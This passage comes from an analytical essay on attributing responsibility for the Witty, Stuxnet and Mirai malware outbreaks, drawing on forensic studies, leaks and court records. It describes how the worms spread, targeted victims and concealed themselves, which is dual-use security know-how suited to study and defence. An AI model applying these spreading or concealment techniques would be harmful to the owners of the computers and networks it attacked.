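One source sent working copies of Witty to addresses that did not follow the generator's sequence. The toy worm could never send a packet to address 12, so a packet that arrived there must have come from a different program. This source's packets were also all the same length, and the addresses it targeted all followed one restricted pattern. The source appeared very near the start of the recording but not before the outbreak, so it was unlikely to be left over from earlier testing.

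Kumar and colleagues concluded that one machine was very probably patient zero, running a separate program that the attacker had used to launch the worm. They knew of no earlier case in which anyone had found patient zero for a major worm. They gave law enforcement the machine's address, which belonged to a European retail internet provider.

This is unusually direct evidence of where the human act took place. Someone started the launching program on that machine, while the other infected machines were following the worm's rules. It remained unclear how many machines the launching program had infected directly.

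### The early victims and the insider theory

Shannon and Moore counted 110 infected machines in the first ten seconds. They calculated that the probability of one copy finding that many by chance was less than one in $10^{607}$. They inferred that the attacker had either started with a hit list (addresses of vulnerable machines collected in advance) or already controlled the machines. Weaver and Ellis preferred the second explanation, partly because nobody could tell a vulnerable machine from a patched one without attacking it.

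A year later Kumar, Weaver and colleagues favoured the hit-list explanation. They had found 135 infected machines in one block of addresses at a US military installation, 110 of which appeared within ten seconds of the outbreak's start. These machines were running the ordinary worm, restarts included, so the attacker did not seem to be controlling them specially. Their seeds showed that they had all been switched on exactly 29 days earlier, perhaps after an upgrade that installed the ISS software. The researchers speculated that the attacker knew about the installation. Since the worm had also appeared so soon after the flaw became public, they suggested that the attacker was an ISS "insider".

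The paper presented this as speculation, but it was a serious suggestion to make about a company's staff. eWeek's *Report Says Military Computers Helped Spread Witty Worm* (2005) said that an ISS employee might have tipped off the author or even written the worm. McLellan (2005), in *analysis of the Witty worm*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, called the grounds flimsy. An outsider could have identified ISS customers by, for example, watching which addresses bounced messages on its support mailing lists. Gary Longsine, in a comment on Schneier's *Analysis of the Witty Worm* (2005), suggested searching the web for likely customers and scanning their networks. He also pointed out that an author targeting the military could have confined the worm to military addresses.

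Longsine's scanning idea has the problem Weaver and Ellis had raised, that a scan would have shown nothing useful unless it exploited the flaw. The mailing lists are a better suggestion. But both critics accepted that there had been a list of targets.

### Why there was probably no hit list

Robert Graham, who created BlackICE, argued in Errata Security's *Witty Worm* (2014) that the list had never existed. Some ISS products ran on sensors that read all the traffic on a network link, whatever its destination. An ordinary machine can be infected only by a packet sent to its own address, which is about one random packet in 4.3 billion, but a sensor that monitors a 256th of the internet can be infected by one in 256. An infected machine with a fast connection sent more than 11,000 packets a second, so on average it would hit such a sensor in about a fiftieth of a second. The odds Shannon and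 Moore calculated do not apply to these sensors.

According to Graham, the military addresses belonged to Fort Huachuca in Arizona, home of the Army unit that monitored the rest of the Army's networks. The sensors were at bases around the country but used the fort's addresses.

Kumar and colleagues had considered passive monitoring but discounted it because many of the early machines had started to spread the worm before any known copy had sent a packet to any of the 65,536 addresses in those machines' block. If Graham is right, they checked the wrong addresses, because the sensors were watching traffic to other parts of the Army's network. His account also explains how patient zero could start an outbreak with such a restricted pattern of addresses. Kumar and colleagues had found no victim whose own address fitted the pattern and inferred that patient zero must have used a list first, but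 on Graham's account a sensor could be infected by traffic to a matching address without having one itself.

Graham supported the theory with evidence from the worm's packets. Witty padded each packet to a random length of at least 768 bytes, using whatever was in the infected machine's memory. Patient zero's packets were only 647 bytes long, so each machine it infected directly had to add at least 121 bytes, and all later copies descended from that machine carried the same 121 bytes. If patient zero had infected a hundred machines from a list, there should have been about a hundred versions of those bytes, but Graham found only two. The machine that produced one of them was the ancestor of 95 per cent of the infections in later generations. The first packet to reach CAIDA's telescope was already several generations old.

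He was not a neutral party, since ISS had bought his company and he had reviewed the faulty code. In Errata Security's *Witty 10 Years Later* (2014), he accepts part of the blame for the flaw. He also concedes that ruling out forged padding would take more data about the Army's sensors. But anyone with a complete recording of the packets can check the count of two, and Paxson has since accepted that the deployment of sensors was huge. The attacker could still have aimed the first packets at one or two Army machines, but the evidence can be explained without that.

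On this account, the launching program infected two machines directly, and the other early infections resulted from the worm's rules and the Army's choice of sensors. Researchers had mistaken roughly a hundred automatic infections for human choices and then drawn conclusions about the attacker's knowledge and target. Graham says he tried, without much success, to convince the Army that it had not been the target, and that many in the military still believed in 2014 that it had been.

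Without the list, the insider theory rests mostly on how quickly the worm appeared. Someone with early knowledge of the flaw would have had over a week to write the worm, but Weaver and Ellis thought a skilled programmer could also have written it in under two days, or prepared most of it before a suitable flaw appeared. Graham argues that ISS fixed the flaw too quickly for an insider to have had time, but this is unconvincing because the worm came ten days after the fix. He guesses that the worm's author came from the circle around eEye, but admits he has no proof.

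### A machine, not a person

Finding patient zero gave the police the address of a computer, which could have belonged to the worm's author or to a stranger whose machine the author had broken into. Kumar and colleagues note that attackers can hide by working through a chain of hijacked machines, and that the author made a mistake by running a different program on patient zero. If the author had launched the ordinary worm there, its packets would have followed the sequence, as packets from the other infected machines did.

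The reconstruction also required the worm's code and a way to replay its choices. A cryptographically strong random number generator with a well-chosen key would have made replaying them very hard. Kumar and colleagues thought many attackers would keep using simple generators, because worm code has to be compact and earlier worm writers had made mistakes with even simple ones. *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things* later made use of a design flaw in Mirai's generator. Stuxnet's investigators had an easier source, since its copies carried records of the machines they had infected.

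## Stuxnet: a narrow target, a wide spread and a disputed escape

In June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, was investigating why some computers in Iran kept crashing and restarting. It found a worm, now known as Stuxnet, that had been spreading for a year. Its makers had built it to damage centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope that reactors and bombs need. Their target was almost certainly Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, where the control computers had no internet connection. Stuxnet appears to have reached them anyway, along with about 100,000 ordinary computers in Iran and abroad.

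Stuxnet was apparently the work of the United States and Israel. The main dispute is about how it spread beyond its intended target. Either a programming mistake let it out of the Iranian plant it targeted, or it spread from Iranian companies that the attackers had deliberately infected.

### A payload for one kind of plant

The most detailed public analysis of the code is Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, by three analysts at the antivirus company. The payload they describe acted on programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run machinery. Engineers program these from Windows PCs. On a PC with the right Siemens software, Stuxnet replaced the file that handled communication with the controller, which allowed it to insert its own instructions and hide them from anyone who looked. Several conditions had to hold before it did any damage:

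- The controller had to be a particular Siemens model, the S7-315-2, with a particular communications module.
- It had to be connected to at least 33 frequency converters (devices that set the speed of a motor) of two types, one made by Fararo Paya in Tehran and the other by Vacon in Finland.
- The motors had to be running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz, or cycles per second.

The inserted code then counted readings in that range, up to 60 a minute. The counter started at 1,187,136 and had to reach 2,299,104, which took at least

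$$\frac{2{,}299{,}104 - 1{,}187{,}136}{60} \approx 18{,}533 \text{ minutes},$$

or about 13 days. Next it ran the motors at 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes and let normal operation resume. About 27 days later it slowed them to 2 hertz and brought them back up to 1,064, which took 50 minutes. The two attacks then alternated roughly once a month.

Ralph Langner, a specialist in the security of industrial control systems, compared the code with what was known about the plant. According to his paper *To kill a centrifuge*, the centrifuges at Natanz normally turned at 63,000 revolutions a minute (1,050 hertz), close to the middle of the range that the code required. The faster attack raised this speed by about a third. The slower one took the rotors through speeds at which they vibrate and may break. Symantec found that the code hid this from operators by playing back recorded speeds, while Langner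 says it merely stopped the controller from updating the old ones. On either account, the screens would have shown nothing unusual.

The worm contained a second payload, which its makers had disabled. It was written for six groups of 164 devices, and each cascade (a linked set of centrifuges) at Natanz had 164 centrifuges. Symantec found that the code divided each group into 15 clusters and would have acted on every device in the first two and last two clusters, but on none in the largest. Symantec could not tell what the devices were. Langner's explanation, which fits this pattern well, is that the attack closed valves at both ends of a cascade but not at the stage where gas entered, so gas kept flowing in and the pressure rose.

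All this is strong evidence of intent, because someone who wanted to wreck Siemens equipment in general would have had no reason to write the checks. The evidence identifies the type of plant more firmly than the site. In February 2011 Symantec still gave a gas pipeline and a power plant as examples of the likely target. *Stuxnet* (2014), from the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, describes centrifuges as the most likely target but leaves open whether they were at Natanz, Fordow or somewhere else.

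Langner also concluded that the attackers wanted to wear out centrifuges and baffle Iran's engineers, not destroy the plant in one go. He inferred this from how the attackers treated the plant's protection system, which shut off failing centrifuges so that the rest could keep running. The disabled payload included code for interfering with that system, but the later attack left the system working.

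Stuxnet's effect is harder to establish than its aim. *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon*, an excerpt from a 2014 book by the journalist Kim Zetter, reports that the number of centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz fell by 984 between June and November 2009. That is exactly six times 164, but the match is weaker evidence of Stuxnet's involvement than it looks. Technicians tended to shut down whole cascades, so the total would often be a multiple of 164 whatever the cause. Langner cautions that the problems of 2009 could in theory have had nothing to do with Stuxnet. Still, Morton's *Stuxnet, Flame, and Duqu* quotes Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, acknowledging in November 2010 that hostile software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges".

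### A spreading half with almost no target checks

The half of the code that spread the worm required none of this equipment. It infected most 32-bit versions of Windows then in use, whether or not the machine had Siemens software on it. Symantec found that it could spread through:

- USB sticks, using a flaw that started the worm as soon as someone viewed the stick's contents;
- two further Windows flaws, one in printer sharing and one in file sharing;
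- shared folders on a local network;
- a password that Siemens had built into one of its database products;
- the project files that engineers use to program Siemens controllers.

Symantec counted four zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker has a fix. Two helped the worm spread and two gave it full control of a machine it had already entered. (A security magazine had in fact published the printer flaw in April 2009, but Microsoft had not fixed it.)

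Spreading widely helped Stuxnet reach its target. The PCs that program controllers are usually kept off any network, so the worm had to move through other machines and then cross over on a USB stick. Stuxnet had command servers in Malaysia and Denmark, and copies on the same network passed newer versions to one another, but an operator could not expect to send an order to a PC inside the plant. The makers therefore put everything needed for the sabotage into each copy, including the rules that determined what happened at the centrifuges.

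### The built-in limits

Witty had no limits on its spread at all, and NotPetya, a later state operation, had weaker ones than Stuxnet. Symantec's analysis shows several in the version of March 2010:

| Limit | What it did |
|---|---|
| Three infections per USB stick | The worm deleted its files from a stick once that stick had infected three computers |
| 21 days | A computer stopped infecting sticks three weeks after the worm reached it |
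| 1 June 2011 | Copies stopped using the printer flaw |
| 24 June 2012 | Copies stopped infecting sticks and installing themselves on new computers |
| Local networks only | Copies did not search the internet for machines to attack |

The cap on how many computers each stick could infect did not limit the total. Suppose each infected computer passes the worm to one stick, and that stick infects three more computers before the files disappear. One computer leads to three, then nine, then 27, and the eighth round adds 6,561. At three weeks a round, that takes less than six months. The outbreak would shrink only if fewer than one in three infected computers ever passed the worm to a stick. The cap also did not limit spread over local networks. Morris's one-in-seven rule had a similar weakness, because it restricted what happened at each infection attempt but not the number of attempts.

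It did reduce the number of infected sticks that somebody could examine, which suggests that the makers cared more about secrecy than about containment. They also seem to have reconsidered at least one limit. According to Symantec, the April 2010 version differed only slightly from the March one, but it set a later date for the worm to stop spreading by USB stick.

The limits show that the makers foresaw copies surviving for years. Before contacting a command server, a copy tested its internet connection by trying to reach Microsoft's websites. This test would have been pointless if the worm ran only on isolated machines, so the makers at least knew that it would infect computers outside the plant that were not its final target. It is less clear whether they regarded tens of thousands of infections abroad as practically certain, which is knowledge under the Model Penal Code, or only as a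 risk worth taking. Symantec suggests that they may have considered the collateral damage necessary to reach the target.

Most of those computers suffered no sabotage because they failed the payload's checks. But the checks were not perfect. Symantec found leftover code from the disabled payload that would alter three bytes in a controller's memory if the controller contained a data block with a certain number. A plant with no connection to uranium could have had such a block.

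### How many computers it infected

Like the Morris worm, Stuxnet would have been nearly invisible to a network telescope, so Symantec monitored traffic to the worm's two command servers from 20 July 2010. By 29 September it had counted about 100,000 infected machines, about 60 per cent of them in Iran, and had recorded connections from more than 155 countries.

This count leaves out every infected computer that could not reach the internet, including those of most interest. It also leaves out later infections in Iran, where Symantec stopped seeing new ones on 22 August, most likely because Iran had blocked connections to the servers. The true total and Iran's share were therefore probably both higher. Kaspersky puts the total at hundreds of thousands but does not explain how it got that figure.

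### The worm's record of its own journey

Each time Stuxnet infected a computer, it added an entry to a list inside itself, recording the time, the computer's name, its network domain and usually its internet address. Each new copy carried the whole list, so anyone who recovered a copy could trace its chain of infections back to the first computer.

Suppose an analyst recovers one copy with the list A, B, D and another with the list A, B, C, E. Both chains started at A and split after B, so the two copies together record five infections. Symantec used this method on 3,280 copies, many of them supplied by other security companies, and reconstructed about 12,000 infections. Unlike the analysts who studied Witty, it did not need to replay random numbers.

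All the infection chains went back to ten initial infections at five organisations, each with a presence in Iran. Symantec published this finding in February 2011 without naming the organisations. In November 2014 Kaspersky identified them from the domain names in its own collection of more than 2,000 copies of the worm.

| Company, as Kaspersky identified it | Initial infections | What the records show |
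|---|---|---|
| Foolad Technic | 23 June 2009, 26 April 2010 | The same computer both times |
| Behpajooh | 28 June 2009, 23 March 2010, 13 May 2010 | The March infection spread furthest |
| Neda Industrial Group | 7 July 2009 | No known spread outside the company |
| Control-Gostar Jahed | 7 July 2009 (Symantec has 19 July) | No known spread outside the company |
| Probably Kalaye Electric | 11 May 2010 | Three computers on one day |

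The first four companies worked on industrial control systems. Kaspersky was not sure that the fifth was Kalaye Electric, which developed centrifuges, because the domain was "Kala" and could also have belonged to an oil company, Kala Naft.

The March 2010 version accounted for 69 per cent of the recorded infections. It started from a single computer at Behpajooh, so about 8,300 of the 12,000 infections trace back to that machine. Kaspersky thinks it was a laptop, because its internet address changed within a week. On 24 April the worm moved from Behpajooh's network to one that probably belonged to Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker, which was connected to dozens of other businesses. By July that branch had reached companies in Russia and Belarus.

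### Two accounts of the spread

A different account was already well known before Kaspersky published those names. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012), a *New York Times* article based on interviews with unnamed officials, described a joint American and Israeli operation called Olympic Games. In the summer of 2010, officials told President Obama that the worm had escaped. They said that an error in the code had let it spread to an engineer's computer while it was connected to the centrifuges at Natanz. They said that when the engineer left and connected the computer to the internet, the worm did not detect that its environment had changed and began copying itself around the world.

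Sanger wrote that the worm was never supposed to leave the machines at Natanz. In a radio interview that Michigan Public published as *'Obama's Secret Wars' Against America's Threats* (2012), he said that he and his colleagues "had it backward" when they first thought that intelligence officials had released the worm on the internet, hoping it would get into the plant.

The worm's records suggest that the first idea was closer to the truth, although the worm was released at chosen companies and not on the open internet. *Iranian contractor named as Stuxnet* (2014) quotes Liam O'Murchu, who co-wrote Symantec's dossier, as saying that "every Stuxnet sample we have ever seen originated outside of Natanz". In *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets*, Grooten (2014) took the Symantec and Kaspersky findings together as a correction of the escape story.

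There are limits to what these records can prove:

- They cover about 12,000 infections, or at most an eighth of the total. Symantec's *Updated W32.Stuxnet Dossier Available* acknowledges that this is only a percentage of the known infections. A chain that began inside the plant could be missing because nobody recovered a copy from it.
- O'Murchu's remark is about where each chain began. It would still be true if the worm had travelled from a contractor into Natanz and then out again on somebody's laptop.
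- The times come from the infected computers' clocks, which may have been wrong.
- The list gives the first computer but not the person who infected it, or how. Kaspersky noticed that Foolad Technic's first infection came only hours after somebody had compiled the program, and argued that this almost ruled out a USB stick. That depends on both clocks being right.

Given the second point, Sanger's account of the engineer remains possible, but the worldwide outbreak can be explained without it. Most of the recorded infections have a documented starting point at Behpajooh, and Kaspersky followed them from there to a steelmaker and on to other countries.

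The supposed coding error is also hard to find. Symantec lists the checks that Stuxnet made before infecting a computer, including the date, the version of Windows and the antivirus software, and none of them could have detected whether the computer was inside the plant. The code doesn't explain why one release spread so much further than the others, either. Somebody infected Behpajooh again in May 2010 with an almost identical version, which hardly spread. That version had less time to spread before the worm was discovered, and Symantec warns that its sample may be skewed. But the most likely explanation is that the March copy happened to reach a much better connected network.

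Sanger's dates also conflict with other accounts. He writes that a new version knocked out almost 1,000 centrifuges in the weeks after the worm's discovery in 2010. Zetter dates a fall of nearly that size to 2009, and Morton reports that Iran had removed 984 centrifuges by February 2010. There may have been two such episodes, but the three versions Symantec described all date from before the discovery.

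The meeting Sanger's sources described may still have taken place. They were recounting what officials told the president within days of the worm's "escape", months before Symantec published its reconstruction, and those officials may have been guessing. One of them said the Israelis seemed to have modified the code. This could be a garbled reference to the March 2010 version, which began using the USB flaw that made the worm spread more easily. Even people inside an operation may not know what their code has done once it is running on other people's machines.

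Stuxnet's operators apparently released it outside Natanz and relied on it to spread from one organisation to the next until it got in. "Escape" therefore seems the wrong word for most of what happened, because it implies that the worm was confined to Natanz and broke out. The same code could carry the worm from a contractor to Natanz or to a steelmaker. Kaspersky says that the attackers lost control because of "certain errors or design flaws", but it does not identify an error, and the worm could have spread this widely without one.

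The operators may have wanted some copies to come back out of the plant. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Stuxnet software worm hit 5 industrial facilities in Iran* reports that the list of infected computers would have let the worm's authors check whether it had reached its target. At a plant with no internet connection, this check would work only if a copy, or the information in it, left the building. Nobody has shown that the operators used the list this way.

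### Langner's argument that they accepted exposure

An earlier version of Stuxnet spread much less. An unidentified person uploaded a copy to VirusTotal, a shared malware-scanning service, in 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was then. Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5* explains that this version copied itself only into Siemens project files, so it could reach a new computer only inside such a file, on a USB stick or by email. Its payload was the pressure attack that the makers later disabled.

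Langner thinks the difference shows that the attackers had become more willing to risk detection. The early version looked like an ordinary Siemens project, perhaps a pirated one. The later version had zero-days and stolen digital certificates that made its components look like legitimate drivers, and any antivirus researcher who came across it would see that it was unusual. Its attack on rotor speeds was also cruder, and staff might have heard 164 centrifuges slow almost to a stop and speed up again. Langner speculates that some of the attackers saw an advantage in showing the world what such a weapon could do, though he calls it a stretch to say they wanted to be discovered.

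The weaker claim is more convincing. Anyone who adds self-replication to a secret weapon and releases it through companies with many business partners must see that this makes discovery more likely. But the later version hid its files on USB sticks, deleted them after three infections and concealed its changes to the controllers. Those features took work, and people who no longer cared about secrecy would probably not have bothered.

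Langner also offers a more practical explanation, that the attackers may have lost the ability to infect the plant's authorised staff directly. Later reporting supports this. In 2019 Zetter and the Dutch journalist Huib Modderkolk reported for Yahoo News that, at the request of the CIA and Israel's Mossad, Dutch intelligence had recruited an engineer who helped get the early version into Natanz in 2007. In 2024 the newspaper de Volkskrant identified the infiltrator as a Dutch engineer, Erik van Sabben. Both reports relied on unnamed intelligence sources. If they are right, the attackers once had a person to carry the worm inside and later used contractors who did not know they were carrying it. That would explain why the 2009 and 2010 versions had to spread so much more widely.

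### Who made it

Stuxnet's code contains much evidence about its target but little about who wrote it. Symantec estimated that the project may have taken five to ten core developers six months, not counting managers and testers, and that they would have needed a copy of the industrial equipment to test their work. This suggests a well-funded organisation with detailed knowledge of the plant, and several governments had reason to want Iran's programme slowed.

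Two possible clues in the code pointed towards Israel, but both are poor evidence. The worm would not infect a computer if a certain setting contained the number 19790509. Read as a date, this is 9 May 1979, when Iran executed Habib Elghanian, a prominent Jewish Iranian. The code also contained a folder name, "myrtus", which is Latin for myrtle. Some people linked it to the biblical queen Esther, whose Hebrew name means the same, but the name could also stand for "my RTUs", a term for devices like the ones Stuxnet attacked. Symantec warned against drawing conclusions from either clue, since attackers would naturally want to implicate somebody else.

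The case against the United States and Israel therefore rests mainly on leaks. Sanger's sources included current and former American, European and Israeli officials. Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012) links to a second report, by Ellen Nakashima and Joby Warrick of the *Washington Post*, whose sources were also officials. The leaks agree with the technical evidence in places. Sanger's officials said, for instance, that they had wanted the Iranians to blame bad parts or their own incompetence, which is close to the aim that Langner inferred from the code. (Langner was writing after Sanger's article appeared, so his reading is not fully independent of it.)

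When Sanger wrote, the US government had never admitted using a cyberweapon, and neither it nor Israel is known to have acknowledged Stuxnet since. The leaks are good evidence that the two governments ran the operation together, but they do not show which was responsible for the wide spread. At the meeting Sanger describes, Vice President Biden blamed the Israelis, while the official who briefed him said he did not know whether Americans had been involved in the change.

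## Mirai: code that passed from its authors to many operators

Stuxnet's makers kept its source code to themselves, but one of Mirai's authors posted his group's code on a criminal forum on 30 September 2016, two months after the first infections. Other people were soon running botnets built from it, so knowing who wrote Mirai is little help in finding out who was behind a particular Mirai attack.

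Mirai infected cheap internet-connected devices, such as security cameras, video recorders and home routers, many of which still had their factory passwords. Operators used them for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which thousands of machines send traffic to one target until it can no longer respond. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) tracks the infections over seven months and estimates that they peaked at about 600,000 devices.

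### How it spread and how it attacked

The published code shows a cycle with four steps:

1. An infected device sent probes to random internet addresses, looking for machines that accepted remote logins through Telnet, an old protocol. It skipped a built-in list of addresses.
2. When a machine answered, the device tried ten pairs of username and password, picked at random from a list of 62. If one worked, it sent the address and the login to a report server.
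3. The report server alerted a loader, a separate program that logged in, checked what kind of system it had reached and installed the matching version of Mirai.
4. The newly infected device deleted the program file, shut down any rival malware, started scanning and waited for orders from the command server.

Each time Mirai tried to break into a device, it guessed ten username and password pairs from a list of 62. If every pair is equally likely to come up, a device whose login is on the list has a 16 per cent chance of being broken into in any one round of guesses. After ten rounds the chance is 83 per cent, and rounds were frequent because hundreds of thousands of devices were scanning. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but a device that kept its old password could be infected again.

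Mirai differed from the Morris worm and Witty in two ways that matter for blame. First, infected devices found new victims, but the loader, running on the operator's own equipment, copied the code onto them. An operator who regretted the growth could have switched the loader off, whereas Morris could only try to warn strangers. Second, although growth was automatic, devices attacked only when someone sent a command giving the target, method and duration.

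Antonakakis and colleagues also saw how the first botnet started. On 1 August 2016 a single address at an American hosting company scanned the internet for about two hours. About 40 minutes later, 834 devices began scanning within one minute, and 11,000 were infected within ten. After that, the number of infected devices doubled about every 75 minutes, which corresponds to a $K$ of roughly 0.55 per hour, less than a third of Code Red's. At that rate, growing from one infected device to 834 would have taken twelve hours. Most likely, the opening burst happened because the first scan had collected logins, which the loader then used to infect devices. A similar burst at the start of the Witty outbreak misled researchers for years, but the Mirai records include the preparatory scan.

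### Counting the infected devices

Mirai scanned at random, so a network telescope could record its probes. Antonakakis and colleagues used one that covers 4.7 million addresses and belongs to Merit Network, a non-profit network operator. Mirai's probes also had an accidental signature. A request to open a connection includes a sequence number, which is normally random, but Mirai set it equal to the address it was probing. The chance of a random match is one in $2^{32}$, so about 86 of the roughly 370 billion packets the telescope recorded should have matched, but more than 116 billion did.

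The signature was less useful for counting devices. Matching probes came from 55.4 million different addresses, over ninety times the estimated peak number of infected devices, because internet providers often move home customers to new addresses. The researchers instead counted how many addresses were actively scanning at the start of each hour. This method gave estimates of 200,000 to 300,000 infected devices in September 2016, about 600,000 at the end of November and about 100,000 by late February.

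These totals combine many botnets. People who reused the code generally kept its signature, so researchers could use the telescope to identify devices infected with Mirai but not to separate them by operator.

### Telling the botnets apart

To separate them, the researchers collected copies of the programs. They and the internet company Akamai ran decoys that looked like vulnerable devices and saved whatever attackers tried to install. Together with samples from VirusTotal, this gave them 1,028 Mirai programs, from which they extracted 67 domain names of command servers and 48 different password lists.

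"Understanding the Mirai Botnet" grouped Mirai's command-and-control domains by the IP addresses they had pointed to. For example, if domain A has pointed to address 1, domain B to addresses 1 and 2, and domain C to address 2, all three form one group because B shares an address with each of the others. Domain D, which has only pointed to address 3, stays outside it. This method gave 33 groups that shared no infrastructure with one another. The largest had 112 domains and 92 addresses.

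Password lists gave a second way to sort the samples. The released code had 46 different passwords, and later operators added their own to reach more kinds of device. Across all the samples there were 371. Since operators edited the list in different ways, the researchers could draw a family tree of the lists, with the released one at the root of the later variants. Changes to the rest of the code helped too. Three of the largest groups show how differently operators treated what they had been given:

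| Group | Changes to the code | Best-known targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original botnet | The website KrebsOnSecurity and the French hosting company OVH |
| 6 | No pattern of changes found | Dyn and gaming services |
| 2 | Looked for a flaw in home routers, stopped avoiding US Department of Defense addresses, generated new domain names for its command servers | Lonestar Cell, a Liberian telephone company |

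The data on what groups 6 and 2 attacked comes from a program that Akamai wrote to pose as an infected device. The program started running on 27 September 2016, after the attacks on KrebsOnSecurity and OVH. It connected to 484 command servers and recorded the orders they sent. After merging duplicates, the researchers counted 15,194 attacks over five months. Most targeted single addresses, and many targeted game servers.

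Antonakakis and colleagues say they could not conclusively link each group of domains to a distinct operator. Mirai attacks targeted 47 of the 484 command servers, which looks like rivalry between separate operators. But many groups attacked the same victims, which the researchers took as a hint of a common operator. That hint is weak because a customer who rented several botnets would leave the same pattern.

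### The attacks by Mirai's authors

Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, aged 20 or 21, pleaded guilty in Alaska on 8 December 2017 to conspiring to violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by operating Mirai. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2017), Jha admitted that the group built the botnet to attack business competitors and people they held grudges against, to rent it out, and to extort protection money from hosting companies. In August 2016, Jha directed an attack on an American company and demanded payment from it to stop. More than 300,000 devices eventually joined the botnet.

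In this case the authors were also the operators, and they wanted both the spread and the attacks. They had conspired to commit intentional damage, the most serious of the three tiers of offence in the current statute, so there was no need to argue about comma placement or foresight, as there was in Morris's appeal. Because the charge was conspiracy, the maximum sentence was five years.

The attacks still caused some collateral damage. The charging document, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2017), alleges that they were large enough to damage many servers near the target on the network. Mirai could also attack a whole range of addresses at once, which made the usual defences useless. Anyone who chooses that option should expect damage to neighbouring machines.

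Renting out the botnet makes it harder to tell who did what, because a customer could choose the target. Jha admitted that customers had attacked others with his group's approval, which is enough to make the group legally responsible but does not show who ordered a given attack. On 21 September 2016 a flood of 623 gigabits per second hit the website of Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers cybercrime. Antonakakis and colleagues compared 12,847 of the attacking addresses with those scanning their telescope, found that 96.4 per cent matched, and traced the attack to group 1. This identifies the botnet with great confidence, but the plea agreement names no targets, so it leaves open whether one of the three authors or a paying customer ordered the attack.

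The court in Alaska sentenced all three in September 2018 to five years' probation and 2,500 hours of community service, with restitution of $127,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Hackers’ Cooperation with FBI Leads to Substantial Assistance in Other Complex Cybercrime*. In the *Government’s Motion for Downward Departure Pursuant to U.S.S.G. § 5K1.1* (2018), prosecutors had recommended an 85 per cent reduction in sentence and credited the men with well over 1,000 hours of work for the government. Some of that work was attribution, including helping researchers match criminals' nicknames to real people and volunteering to meet suspects and record them secretly.

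Jha received a heavier penalty in New Jersey the next month, for attacks on Rutgers University that began in 2014, long before Mirai. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Hacker Who Launched Attacks On Rutgers University Ordered To Pay $8.6m* reports that he was sentenced to pay that amount and serve six months of home confinement.

### How they were found, and why Jha gave the code away

Krebs identified Jha before prosecutors did. He published Jha's name in January 2017 after a four-month investigation, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2017) reports. Jha denied responsibility at the time and told Krebs, "Whoever is responsible for this is a sociopath." Krebs's site, KrebsOnSecurity, says it was the first to identify two of the likely authors.

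The plea agreement doesn't explain how the FBI traced Mirai to Jha, but it does describe evidence that investigators could have found. He advertised the botnet on criminal forums under the names "Anna Senpai" and "ogmemes", and he ran Mirai on his own hardware at his family's home. He later securely erased the virtual machine he had used for it.

He also admitted that he posted the code to create "plausible deniability" in case the police found it on a computer he controlled. (The agreement dates this to autumn 2017, apparently by mistake, since the code had been public for a year by then.) When only a few people have a program's source code, finding it on someone's computer is close to proof that he helped write it or knows who did, but it proves almost nothing once anyone can download the code. Publication could not explain a copy dated before 30 September 2016, though, or records of orders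 sent to the botnet in August. That may be why he erased the virtual machine as well.

Plea agreements are negotiated, and Jha may have had other reasons for posting the code. But he had little to gain by admitting to this reason if it was untrue.

*Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases* states that the authors' involvement in the original Mirai botnet ended when Jha posted the code, and that other criminals have used variants since. The conspiracy charge against him runs only to 4 October 2016. U.S. prosecutors therefore took a narrower view of an author's responsibility than the courts did in the case of Morris, who was held responsible for break-ins at computers he had never chosen. The difference is defensible because Morris's copies followed his rules with nobody else involved, whereas somebody who downloaded Mirai had to set up servers,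 start the infections and order the attacks.

In ordinary moral terms, Jha still bears some blame for what followed, even if the people who used the code bear more. He had been promoting Mirai to criminals on such forums for weeks, so he knew who would be reading and could have predicted that some of them would use it. Because of the guilty pleas, no court had to decide whether he was also legally responsible for what they did.

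### The Dyn outage: an ordered attack with unintended victims

Three weeks after the release, on 21 October 2016, a botnet attacked Dyn, a company that translated website names into internet addresses for its customers. The customers' own servers kept working, but for several hours many people's browsers could not find Twitter, Netflix, PayPal and other large sites. Some people at first suspected a hostile government because the disruption was so large.

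Antonakakis and colleagues found 23 recorded commands to attack Dyn, sent between 11:07 and 16:55 Universal Time. Most of the first 21 were for attacks of 25 seconds, and the last two were for attacks of one hour and five hours. All the Dyn addresses in these commands belonged to name servers for Sony's PlayStation Network. Between attacks on Dyn, the same botnet attacked Xbox Live and several companies that host games. The researchers concluded that the attacker was probably targeting gaming services, and that the harm to Dyn's other customers was incidental.

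A guilty plea supported them three years later. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Individual Pleads Guilty to Participating in Internet-of-Things Cyberattack in 2016*, the defendant and others built their own Mirai variant in September and October 2016 and used it to try to take the PlayStation Network offline for a sustained period. Prosecutors withheld the defendant's name because the defendant was a juvenile at the time. Sony estimated that it lost about $2.7 million in net revenue.

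Nobody has charged Mirai's authors with this attack. In their Associated Press report on the authors' pleas, Thiessen and O'Brien wrote that prosecutors did not believe the three men were responsible, since the code was already public. Analysing the program would not have identified the attackers either. Group 6, which carried out the attack, had one of the largest botnets in the study but apparently made few changes to Mirai, so any programming habits visible in its code were those of Jha, White and Norman.

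The attack on Dyn was deliberate, because the commands gave Dyn's addresses. But the operators apparently did not want to take down Twitter and the other sites that relied on Dyn. How much they are to blame for that depends on whether they knew that Dyn served other companies and how likely they thought a wider failure was. The press release does not cover this, but the timing of the orders is some evidence. At 22:17, more than eleven hours after the first command, the botnet received an order for another ten-hour attack on Dyn and PlayStation servers. By then the outage was international news. Whoever sent that order almost certainly knew what the earlier ones had done to other sites, which is hard to reconcile with mere negligence.

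Because a botnet's operator chooses again with each command, investigators can compare each choice with what the operator would have known by then.

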